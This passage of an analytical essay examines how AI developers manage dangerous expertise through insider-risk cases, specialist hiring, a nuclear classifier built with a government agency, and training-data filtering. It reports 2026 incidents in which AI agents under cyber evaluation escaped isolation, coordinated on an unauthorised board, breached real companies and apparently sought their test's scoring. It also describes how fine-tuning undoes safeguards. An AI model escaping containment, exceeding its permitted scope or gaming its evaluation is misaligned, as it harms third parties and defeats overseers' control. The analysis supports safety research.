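| Peter Williams | Two counts of theft of trade secrets | Pleaded guilty in October 2025; 87 months in prison |
| Juan Ricardo Palacio Escobar | Three counts of wire fraud | Arrested in October 2026 and indicted |

Goldberg and Martin had faced up to 20 years in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *Two Americans Plead Guilty Targeting Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware*. Williams must also forfeit $1.3 million and pay his former employer and its parent company $10 million, well below the $35 million prosecutors wanted. Authorities have seized $10 million of Martino's assets, and the court set a separate hearing on what he owes his victims.

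### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax to two American senators and to media organisations. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. After a seven-year investigation, the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the US Army's biodefence institute. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors had asked a grand jury to indict him, so no court tested the case against him.

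The US Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) sets out that case. Ivins had created and maintained a batch of anthrax that investigators identified as the parent of the anthrax in the letters. He worked alone in the laboratory on several nights shortly before each set of letters was posted, and never explained this convincingly. He also had a possible motive, because the vaccine programme he had spent his career on was failing, and the attacks revived it.

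At the FBI's request, a committee of independent scientists reviewed the laboratory evidence. According to the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011), the committee found that genetic similarities between the anthrax in the letters and in Ivins's flask were consistent with the FBI's account, but that the investigation had not fully explored other explanations, such as the same genetic changes arising independently. David Relman, the committee's vice chair, said the evidence supported a link to the flask but did not prove one, according to KUNC's *FBI Faulted for Overstating Science in Anthrax Case* (2011).

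The committee took no position on whether Ivins was guilty and saw no classified material. Its doubts don't make his unexplained nights in the laboratory less suspicious, though a defence lawyer might have found an explanation for those too. Prosecutors never had to prove their case against him, which weakens the letters as evidence that a biodefence expert used his knowledge against the public.

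Expertise also hindered the investigation, because Ivins knew so much about anthrax that he played an important part in the early stages of the inquiry. When very few people have the skills to commit a crime, investigators may end up relying on a suspect, as Trenchant did when it put Williams in charge of its investigation. An AI company that suspected one of its two or three weapons specialists would have the same problem and would need an outside expert who had never worked with any of them.

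Knowledge of attacks can also harm an innocent expert. Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the same institute, became a suspect partly because he seemed to know how such an attack would work. People in biodefence often devised attack scenarios for training exercises. The Justice Department later cleared him because he had never had access to the rooms where the institute kept the batch. Truthout's *DOJ, FBI Close Investigation Into 2001 Anthrax Attacks* reports that the government settled his lawsuit over press leaks for nearly $6 million, without admitting wrongdoing. A red teamer's written attack scenarios can likewise look incriminating after a real attack, so she has good reason to want a record of who asked for them.

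### AI security tests that reached real organisations

In 2026, tests of AI systems caused harm that nobody on the testing side seems to have wanted. In July, OpenAI was running a cyber evaluation, which measures how well AI models can break into computers. The models worked as agents, taking long series of actions without a person directing each one. Between 11 and 13 July, some of them broke into Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and data.

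METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on other people's computers.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI realised only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The company therefore had no reliable way to notice an escape or to prevent one. It then moved to contain the agents, and in August it announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks.

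Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during security evaluations dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the evaluations were misconfigured and that malicious software from one model ran on 15 systems. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

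The testers seem to have lacked the security mindset when they set up the tests. Somebody should have asked what would happen if a model treated a real company as part of the exercise, and a separate team could have tried to break out of the test environment before any model went into it. The testers' own knowledge of attacks doesn't seem to have caused the harm. The models had a lot of operational knowledge, but they would have had it without the tests, and a company that skipped the tests could have released the same models without knowing what they could do.

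Experience with human criminals might not have been enough to predict what OpenAI's agents did. METR thought the agents' main aim was apparently to find out how the test was scored, and that stealing the answers was less important. Criminals don't normally rob a third party to learn how their crime will be graded. Somebody who knew Nick Hay's old objection to AIXI, that an agent may go after the source of its reward instead of doing the task, would have been more likely to predict this. The incident is therefore some evidence for premise 5, the claim that understanding attack helps designers deal with the AI system itself, provided that they also know how training can go wrong.

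Pausing work only gives a company time to repair its tests. A better sign of improvement would be a later series of equally difficult tests in which models tried to escape and failed, and the company noticed each attempt within minutes.

### The people who never misuse it

A list of people who misused their expertise can't show how risky it is to give somebody that expertise, however long the list is, because it leaves out the people who used it honestly. Prosecutors don't issue press releases about negotiators who serve their clients honestly, for example. To estimate the risk, one also needs to know how many people have the same knowledge, including those who never misuse it.

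The anthrax case comes closer than most to showing what share of people with access misused it, because investigators counted the people who had access to the relevant laboratories. Even if the Justice Department is right that exactly one of them committed the crime, the share depends on who is included in the count.

| People included | Number | Share who misused access |
|---|---|---|
| Those with access to the laboratory that held the batch in September and October 2001 | 14 | 7.1% |
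| Those with access to that building's secure laboratories since October 1997 | 131 | 0.76% |
| The same, plus a second building, if no name is on both lists | 377 | 0.27% |

The first figure is about 27 times the last, and even the last is probably much too high as a guide to biodefence in general, since people look at Ivins's laboratory only because investigators traced an attack to it. Fifteen American and three foreign laboratories had the same strain of anthrax, and many more worked on other dangerous organisms.

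Statistics about criminals can mislead in the opposite direction, by exaggerating the risk that security professionals pose. The Justice Department says its computer crime section has secured more than 180 convictions since 2020. If, hypothetically, 18 of those convicted came from a security profession of 500,000 people, about one convict in ten would be a security professional, but only about one security professional in 28,000 would have been convicted.

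An AI company can learn little about the rate of misuse from a clean record of its own. If *p* is the yearly chance that a specialist misuses what they know, the largest *p* that leaves at least a 5% chance of no cases in *n* person-years is roughly 3/*n*. The 50 specialists in the earlier insider-risk calculation work 500 person-years in a decade, so a decade without a case would be compatible with a yearly risk as high as 1 in 167 per specialist. To rule out a risk above the 1 in 10,000 assumed in that calculation, the company would need about 30,000 person-years without a case, which would take 50 specialists 600 years.

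Even this estimate is too optimistic, because misuse can go undetected for years. Williams stole for three years, and DigitalMint learned of the investigation into Martino two years after the conspiracy began. If misuse typically takes three years to come to light, a ten-year record is reliable for only about its first seven years. That reduces the company's 500 person-years to 350 and raises the highest risk compatible with its record to about 1 in 117. Companies could pool their records to get more person-years, but each has reasons to keep its worst cases private.

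A denominator alone would still not show that expertise causes misuse. Accountants and administrators also steal from their employers, and some would sell hacking tools if they had access to them. A better test would compare people who have the same access but differ in whether they understand attacks. If both groups misuse their access equally often, restricting access should reduce the risk, and who has studied attacks matters less. The courses would be easier to start with, because a university can give students the same network and laptops, teach attacks to only some of them, and count the incidents of misuse in each group.

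One of the missing figures is the amount of harm that specialists prevent. After the Justice Department disrupted the BlackCat group in December 2023, the FBI gave hundreds of victims a tool it had developed to recover their files, and the department estimates that this saved them about $99 million in ransoms. That is more than the roughly $76.5 million that Martino's clients and the medical company paid. However, the department was assessing its own operation, and some victims might have refused to pay even without the tool.

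## Hiring and partnerships: who supplies the knowledge

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before it released the model. It approached people in fields such as chemistry, biological and nuclear risk, cybersecurity, disinformation, law and healthcare, and counted lived experience as expertise alongside professional knowledge. The experts tested early versions of the model, then versions with some safeguards, and OpenAI used their findings to decide what to research and test next. Before adding the safeguards, OpenAI found increased risks in areas such as planning attacks and finding websites that sell illegal goods.

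This put the access claim into practice, and the advice arrived early enough to be useful. The weak point was the choice of experts. OpenAI chose fields based partly on problems already seen in AI systems and partly on what seemed to interest users, so a danger nobody had noticed might well have had no expert looking for it. The company acknowledged that its testers tended to be highly educated and to have ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that this probably influenced how the testers interpreted some risks.

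### The specialists companies wanted in 2026

By 2026 the largest developers also wanted specialists on their own staff. In March Anthropic advertised for someone to manage its policy on chemical weapons and explosives. According to the advertisement, *Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives* (2026), this person would test what the company's models know about such weapons, write threat models, check users' conversations for signs of misuse, help engineers build detection tools and respond quickly to alarming questions. The fictional developer with the chemistry log in the first section needed a colleague like this.

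Anthropic required a bachelor's degree or the equivalent and preferred a doctorate. It also wanted at least five to eight years of experience in defence against chemical weapons or explosives, so its ideal candidate had learned about weapons by defending against them. But anyone who can write a threat model of how an attacker would make a weapon also has a good deal of operational knowledge, even if she has never made one, so an employer hiring at this level can't get recognition knowledge alone.

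Cyber Daily's *5 years of experience required* (2026) reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were looking for chemical weapons experts. This is accurate for Anthropic but misleading for the OpenAI post it described, *Researcher, Frontier Biological and Chemical Risks*. OpenAI asks for experience in machine-learning engineering or another relevant technical field and a "red-teaming mindset", but not for training in chemistry or biology. The researcher would design and update tests of what models can do, and would presumably get the subject knowledge from colleagues.

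Two of OpenAI's other advertisements describe such colleagues. The *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* needs at least eight years of technical experience with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. The specialist would lead red teaming and run a bounty programme for outside researchers, updating the questions they attack, inviting known experts and judging their submissions. The *Model Policy Manager* needs strong knowledge of chemistry, biology or a related field, and would write the rules for how models handle these subjects and consult specialists inside and outside the company.

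Both posts argue for having an expert on the team as well as access to outside experts. The in-house expert decides which outside experts to consult and can judge whether their work is good.

The table includes a nuclear post that Google DeepMind advertised in the autumn.

| Post | Experience the company asked for | Yearly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, chemical weapons and explosives policy | 5–8 years or more in defence against such weapons | $245,000–285,000 |
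| OpenAI, biological and chemical risk researcher | Machine learning or another relevant technical field | $310,000–460,000 |
| OpenAI, biosafety red teaming | At least 8 years with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks | $158,400–320,000 |
| OpenAI, model policy | Strong expertise in chemistry, biology or a related field | $207,000–295,000 |
| Google DeepMind, nuclear specialist | A doctorate or equivalent experience, and work with a US government laboratory | $174,000–252,000, plus a 15% bonus |

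OpenAI offered higher pay to the engineer than to the biosafety specialist. The difference probably reflects strong competition for machine-learning engineers, and it is a poor measure of whose knowledge contributes more to safety.

In July Anthropic had 32 openings for people to prevent misuse, according to Axios' *Help wanted* (2026). One was for an enforcement analyst on radiological and nuclear harms, and others covered explosives, financial scams and cybercrime. Anthropic wanted people who could think like someone trying to evade detection, which *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* (Constantin, 2026) paraphrased as "think like an attacker".

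As with lie detection, a company would do better to test applicants for this ability than to infer it from their careers. Anthropic could give them old cases with known outcomes, including some where a user who seemed suspicious turned out to be harmless.

Google DeepMind's post raises a different problem, because much of what a nuclear weapons specialist knows is secret. *Google's DeepMind Quietly Hiring Nuclear Physicists* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the company as wanting tests that are "demonstrably unclassified" and use "dual use science proxies for weapons topics". A proxy is a problem from open research that uses similar physics. A model that can't solve it probably can't help much with the weapon either. If a model does solve it, the company has a warning but doesn't know how much harder the secret parts are. Someone who has worked on weapons could judge how good a proxy is, though the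 law may forbid her to explain her reasons to her employer.

These posts all fit the team claim better than the individual claim, because the companies wanted a few specialists to work alongside everyone else. The OpenAI researcher post comes closest to the individual claim, because the company expected an engineer to think like an attacker too.

### An objection to the whole exercise

Stephanie Hare, a technology researcher who co-presents the BBC programme *AI Decoded*, objected when the BBC reported on the Anthropic post. Sim reports in *Anthropic Seeks Weapons Expert Amid Growing AI Safety Concerns* that Hare asked whether it is "ever safe" to let AI systems handle sensitive information about explosives and radiological weapons. Hare added that no international treaty or other regulation covers this work, and that "all of this is happening out of sight."

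In July, when Axios asked about the later openings, Anthropic's spokesperson said the company hires experts in sensitive fields to stress-test its systems and strengthen its defences "before a model ever goes live". This partial answer is a reasonable reply to Hare's first point, because a company that avoided such experts would still release models, but without anyone competent to test them. Hiring a chemist also doesn't put her knowledge into a chatbot, since she can keep a threat model on a computer that is never used for training. But if she uses AI systems to write test questions or mark answers, some of her knowledge will still pass through them, so Hare's worry doesn't disappear.

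The spokesperson's answer didn't address Hare's second point, and she seems to be right about international oversight of this particular work. National law does cover some of the work. OpenAI limits its researcher post to US citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum, because the job may involve technical data under American export controls. Google DeepMind wants its nuclear tests to stay outside those controls. Such rules restrict who may see the information, but they don't require anyone to check whether a company's tests are any good or whether it acts on the results. Anthropic counts knowledge of the treaty banning chemical weapons in an applicant's favour, but governments agreed that treaty in the 1990s without AI models in mind.

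### What an advertisement can prove

Job advertisements are good evidence of which harms a company worries about. Anthropic said it uses such specific titles because it needs to name the exact harm to find the right candidates. Advertisements are much weaker evidence that the company will fill the job or act on what the new employee reports. Sim noted that the chemical weapons post seemed to be attracting relatively few applicants on LinkedIn, and the red teamers in China found that managers didn't act on their reports.

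The salaries aren't strong evidence of commitment either. If all 32 of Anthropic's July openings paid $265,000, the total would be about $8.5 million a year, which is small compared with the company's value, which Poulson puts at $1.2 trillion in *U.S. Government publicly reactivates pilot for Anthropic's Claude*.

Because each post covers one subject, a company could test whether the specialist makes a difference. It could pay outsiders to attack its model on explosives and on a second subject with no new specialist, once before the explosives specialist starts and again a year later. Suppose successful attacks fall from 20% to 8% on explosives and from 20% to 14% on the other subject. The six-point fall on the second subject would suggest how much the model would have improved without the specialist, so the specialist might account for about six points of the fall on explosives. The company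 would also have to check that the model wasn't refusing more legitimate questions, such as those from chemistry students. Even then, the improvement might have another cause, because companies tend to hire specialists for the subjects that worry them most and may assign extra engineers to those subjects at the same time.

### Building a nuclear classifier without the secrets

Anthropic built the nuclear classifier described in the first section with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which holds secret information about nuclear weapons. They worked in several steps, without being able to show each other their confidential material.

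1. In April 2024 the agency's staff began red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet to see whether it would share dangerous nuclear information. They worked in a top-secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a leading AI model. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that they would go on to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot due to run until February 2025.
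2. The agency used what it had learned to write its list of warning signs, and Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier.
3. The agency supplied some example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds more. It ran these through the classifier and sent the agency the results.
4. The agency checked whether the classifier had labelled each prompt correctly. Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and the two repeated the process.

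In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it was using the classifier on a share of Claude's traffic. In testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of harmful prompts and raised no false alarms. These scores call for caution, partly because the test included few harmless prompts. The prompts also grew out of the agency's own examples, so the test measured how well the classifier recognised the kinds of conversation the agency had thought of. If the final figures also come from prompts Anthropic had already used to adjust the classifier, they overstate its accuracy.

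A more natural test happened by accident when some of Anthropic's own red teamers sent Claude worrying nuclear prompts without knowing that the classifier was running. The classifier flagged the prompts. This is encouraging, but the red teamers weren't trying to get around the classifier, as a spy who had read the announcement would.

Checking only some of the traffic is a further limit. If the classifier sees a share *m* of conversations and catches 94.8% of the harmful ones it sees, the chance that it flags someone at least once in *k* harmful conversations is

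1 − (1 − 0.948 × *m*)^*k*

Anthropic didn't give the share. If it were one in ten, the classifier would flag about 9% of people with a single harmful conversation and 63% of people with ten. The 63% figure is optimistic, because someone whose way of asking fools the classifier once will probably fool it again. The company called the classifier an experimental addition in 2025 and may have extended it since.

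Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety. Anthropic has promised that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon, and she called that promise security theatre. She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect.

If she is right about the data, the classifier matters less than the announcement implied. It could still catch a model helping someone combine unclassified facts that are harmless separately, like the puzzle pieces in Lewis and colleagues' comparison. It could also alert Anthropic to a person who wants a weapon, even if Claude has nothing useful to tell them. The agency's testers probably know how much Claude can do, but Anthropic published the classifier's scores without saying what those testers had got out of the model,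 so outsiders can't settle the disagreement.

### A partner or an employee

The partnership was slow. Sixteen months passed between the first tests and the announcement of the classifier, and Anthropic released a newer model for the agency to test within the first year. Hiring also takes time, but a staff specialist can review an alarming conversation the same day, and Anthropic listed rapid response among the duties of its chemical weapons role.

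A partnership protects secrets better than hiring does, because an employee brings far more knowledge into the company than a list of warning signs contains. Anthropic's staff received such a list, so a thief who broke into the company would find much less than one who broke into the agency.

The same secrecy makes borderline cases hard to judge. The agency's experts know what a weapons programme looks like but couldn't see users' conversations, and Anthropic's staff, who could see them, lacked that knowledge. Anthropic could recognise the false alarms about news from the Middle East without the agency's help, but a flagged conversation about reactor physics would be harder to judge. An in-house nuclear analyst might be able to do it.

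A government agency is also more independent than an employee, because its staff don't lose their jobs or shares in the company if they report that a model is dangerous. But the NNSA wasn't disinterested. Axios reported in 2025 that the partnership was also meant to find safe ways of using Claude in top-secret settings. The public knows about the results mainly through Anthropic, which had an interest in presenting the work as a success.

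Anthropic planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar classifiers with the agency. More companies would benefit without the secrets being disclosed to them. But several companies would then depend on one agency, and therefore on good relations with the government.

### After the dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's good relations with the Pentagon broke down in early 2026, when the Pentagon demanded to use Claude for any lawful purpose and the company refused to drop its limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In late February President Trump told federal agencies to "immediately cease" working with Anthropic's technology, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, labelled the company a supply chain risk.

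The NNSA belongs to the Department of Energy, so Trump's order matters more to it than the Pentagon's label does. In March, an agency spokesperson said the department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of the company's technology, according to Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*. Red teaming Claude would seem to count as one of those uses. Press coverage of the dispute doesn't make clear how the review ended or whether the agency still tests Claude.

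Anthropic's relations with other parts of the government have partly recovered. Poulson reports that the company's status as a federal contractor became active again on 12 June, and that in July the Federal Communications Commission restarted a small trial of Claude that it had cancelled in March. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*, the government also lifted separate restrictions on two of the company's newest models. But Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, reports that a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist on 3 September despite comments by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The commission's trial suggests that a civilian agency can work with Anthropic again, but it is only weak evidence that the NNSA does.

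Even if the partnership has ended, Anthropic can presumably keep using the classifier, since its own staff built it and have read the list. But the company would no longer get the agency's tests of new models or any new warning signs. This loss would grow over time, because the agency's testing began with Claude 3 Sonnet and newer models can do far more.

Anthropic was advertising for its own nuclear analyst by July, less than five months after Trump's order. It may have wanted to replace help it had lost or feared losing. But it was also hiring people to work on scams and cybercrime, where the NNSA had never helped it, so the nuclear post may have been part of a larger expansion.

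## Restrictions: vetting staff, withholding results and limiting what models know

AI developers try to keep their knowledge of attacks from leaking through their staff, their documents and their models.

### Vetting and watching the staff

Companies vet and monitor their staff mainly to protect trade secrets. This also gives dangerous knowledge some protection, since a spy with access to the plans for a company's next model can probably read its threat models too.

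*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report from November 2026. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and separates parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic has recruited people from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs watching its own staff. The company told the newspaper that it vets staff strictly, controls their access and monitors them for insider risk.

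In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said that people had sought jobs there under false identities and that it expected more to try. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* adds that the company warned of outsiders pressuring employees to share sensitive data. A company about to sell shares has legal reasons to list every danger it can think of, but Anthropic says the false applications have already happened.

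Checks on applicants can't catch someone a spy recruits after they're hired, so companies also train their staff. In one OpenAI scenario, a stranger with a child befriends an employee at a playground and starts asking about work. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* reports that staff at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings.

In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and accused him of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he had also used an AI tool meant for staff to find out which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. The Straits Times reports that he pleaded not guilty in November, and his lawyer has pointed out that prosecutors haven't accused him of stealing trade secrets or working for a foreign government. If he did use the tool this way, the case shows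 a weakness in dividing access to information among staff, because an assistant that can search all of a company's documents can combine information that the company has kept separate.

OpenAI said its recent actions showed that its security programme was working, but one discovery doesn't show how many devices or spies a company has missed. A consultant who sells security assessments told Mint that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there", but this is a guess. Google had invested in counter-espionage for years when prosecutors indicted one of its former engineers in March 2024. Prosecutors believe he began stealing AI secrets in 2021, according to Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024).

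A company could get better evidence by testing itself. It could have former intelligence officers apply for jobs under false identities and count how many it hires. If it hired none of 30, the true share it would hire could still be as high as about 10%. To test its monitoring, it could leave decoy files on its network and see how often it notices when someone copies one.

### What the restrictions cost

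NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* cites five people who said that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the technical details behind many of its projects. One person said that in August a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to its security infrastructure, which presumably delayed other work. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so tense.

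Dividing access can also make the models harder to check. In the auditing game with the hidden objective, the only team that failed was the one without access to the training data or the model's internal activity. A company that closes its files to most staff may stop a designer from reading a threat model that would have changed her design.

Trust is harder to measure. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google employ many foreign nationals, and Trump administration officials have called employing Chinese nationals a security vulnerability. If a company judges staff by nationality, it will suspect many honest people, some of whom may leave.

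It is also hard to tell a spy from a whistleblower by monitoring staff, because both may copy an alarming test result. The public learned about the debate over the Tumbler Ridge account, and about OpenAI's open code, from people who spoke to journalists anonymously. Stricter monitoring would probably make such reports rarer. A company could reduce this drawback by giving staff a protected way to take safety concerns to an outside body.

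### Publishing conclusions without the evidence

Developers usually release a model with a system card, a report on its abilities and risks. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes two cautious conclusions. Anthropic said it "could not rule out" that Claude Opus 4 could give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to people with a basic scientific background. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution. Readers can tell that the companies were worried, but can't judge how worried they should have been without knowing which tasks the companies set and how well the models did.

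Some of this secrecy is sensible, since a list of questions that a model answered dangerously well would show an attacker where to start. But information hazards don't explain all the gaps. O'Brien and colleagues found that several large developers had mentioned filtering harmful material out of their training data, but none had said precisely what they removed, how, how much, or how they checked that it worked. Disclosing the percentage of data removed would probably not help an attacker, although publishing the list of removed documents could.

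O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but withheld the documents that their filter had removed. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) withheld more after finding, in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, that a safeguard could be undone with few resources. Citing Bostrom, they called their main conclusion a possible information hazard. They published it because people who rely on that safeguard need to know how weak it is, but they withheld the models, the filtered data and the code for undoing the filter.

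That probably slows attackers without stopping them. The protein data came from public sources, and the paper describes the method in enough detail for others to reproduce the results. The same detail lets honest researchers check the finding, so Maiwald and colleagues could hardly have withheld it from attackers alone. A compromise is to share material with people who apply for it, as the makers of one collection of biology papers do.

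Developers could reveal more about their tests without revealing any dangerous answers. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) notes that it is hard to compare tests of uplift, because studies differ in whom they count as a non-expert, which weapons and stages they cover, and how they score a plan. It wants developers to specify five things:

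- who the likely users are
- what information they would have without the model
- which kinds of attack the test imitates
- how testers score the results
- how large an effect has to be before it counts as material

A company could publish most of this for a biological test. If it did so before running the test, outsiders would know that it hadn't moved the threshold after seeing the result. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of the questions, a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone edits the file. An auditor who later saw the questions could recompute the code to confirm that they were the original ones.

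The auditor could check a sample instead of reading everything. If she checked the marking of 60 randomly chosen answers and found no mistakes, she could be about 95% confident that the testers had marked fewer than 5% of the answers wrongly. She would also need to know enough chemistry or biology to judge whether the questions were worth asking, which a random sample can't show. For some cyber tests the problem is temporary, since the testers can publish the details once the owner has fixed the software they attacked.

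An industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum could set a common minimum for what its members disclose. Otherwise a company that publishes a frank account of its tests may look more dangerous than a competitor that publishes nothing.

### Training a model without the dangerous text

A company can't vet the people who download an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can copy. Someone with a copy can remove external filters and fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller set of text. O'Brien and colleagues therefore tested whether a model trained without the dangerous material could resist such tampering.

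They used a stand-in, knowledge of biology that is related to biological threats but fairly harmless in itself. Their filter had two stages.

1. A program searched every document for words from a list that another language model had drawn up. It kept any document with fewer than two of them, which was more than 90% of the total.
2. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, read the rest and decided which to remove.

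The filtering used less than 1% of the compute used for training. For one version of the model, the developers left out the classifier and removed every document that the word list flagged. For the last phase of training, the classifier cleared almost half of the flagged documents, so using a word list alone removes a lot of harmless science.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The standard multiple-choice test could overstate what the models knew, because always picking the longest answer would score 46%. So they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also ran a harder version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, and their general knowledge didn't noticeably suffer.

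They also fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this text as models with the best safeguards added after training. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activity when a dangerous subject comes up. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models.

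This is good evidence that filtering works better than the alternatives, but filtering still isn't strong protection. The 305 million tokens are less than 0.1% of the models' training data. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that such an attack would cost under $100 for somebody who already has the text. O'Brien and colleagues accept that computing power is no real obstacle, but think getting the text might be. The test questions and collection of papers they used cost more than $200,000 to make, and a truly dangerous collection would be harder to assemble.

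That obstacle mostly disappears where the text is public. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of language. This made the largest model worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins and left its other predictions almost unchanged. Most of the loss came from a single family of viruses, and some other families showed hardly any. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the average performance for less than $80, with about 0.4% as much data as the original training.

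### When the user supplies the information

A filtered model can still use what it reads in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions, written by a language model from the abstracts of biology papers and chosen to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. A chatbot that can search the web could therefore regain much of what the filter removed.

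A novice may find a paper that he can't follow, so a model that explains it can help him. O'Brien and colleagues underrate this help when they argue that the model adds little because a user who can find a paper could read it himself. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the abstract, and it worked well combined with filtering. But nothing they tried withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

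Their models also answered only single questions and weren't trained as chatbots. A low score therefore shows that a model doesn't know certain facts, but not how much less useful that makes it to someone planning an attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly calls filtering effective against some unwanted abilities, but adds that it can be expensive and error-prone, and can lower the quality of the remaining data.

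### When toxic text helps

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether training a language model on toxic text can help make it better behaved. They trained small models on a fixed amount of clean text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an internet forum known for abuse, with the 4chan posts making up 0% to 25% of the total. They then tried several ways of making each model less toxic, including steering, which shifts the model's internal activity away from toxicity as it writes.

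The table shows the average toxicity of what the models wrote, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Correction | Clean text only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Training on 4chan posts made the model worse without steering but better with it. Weak steering of the model trained on the posts worked better than strong steering of the model trained without them, and did less damage to the model's ability to predict ordinary text. The benefit of steering began to shrink once the posts exceeded about 10% of the training data.

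Li and colleagues explain this by how a model stores concepts. Each concept corresponds roughly to a direction in the model's internal activity, and a model has to fit in more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions overlap. For a concept *i* whose direction is the unit vector *v*ᵢ, they define its entanglement as

*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over every other concept *j*

A pattern's entanglement is 0 if its direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. In a toy model with 12 patterns and 4 dimensions, at least one pattern must have an entanglement of 0.43 or more. Patterns that were rare in the toy model's training data were more entangled, and adding more examples of them reduced their entanglement. If toxicity works the same way, suppressing it in a model trained on very little toxic text would also suppress something harmless.

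The evidence for better resistance to attack is weaker. With strong steering, a standard jailbreaking method succeeded on 46% of 200 prompts against the clean model and 38.5% against the other model. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in eight.

### Why the two findings can both be true

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data works for limiting a model's knowledge but not its tendencies. Making a weapon requires precise facts that appear in few documents, so a filter can remove most of those documents. A model can learn to be abusive from ordinary text, with hardly any facts, so its developers would rather it had a clear idea of what to avoid.

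*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) offers some support for this. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered model did about as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power, and scored close to chance on two medical exams. Yet its internal activity still distinguished medical text from other text almost as well as an unfiltered model's did. After training to refuse health questions, it refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary questions.

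The filtered model seemed able to recognize medical topics without having usable medical knowledge. Rathi and Radford think it had learned to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is enough for a refusal. But filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer couldn't rely on one to decide which of two dangerous subjects called for more caution. The filtering method also mattered, since a model with whole medical documents removed from its training data refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

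The experiment also shows that filtering can make a model's answers worse for users. One of the filtered models answered a question about dry lips by saying that they can be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. If a developer removed too much biology, students would get similarly poor answers from a model that still sounded confident.

### One model for the public and another for vetted users

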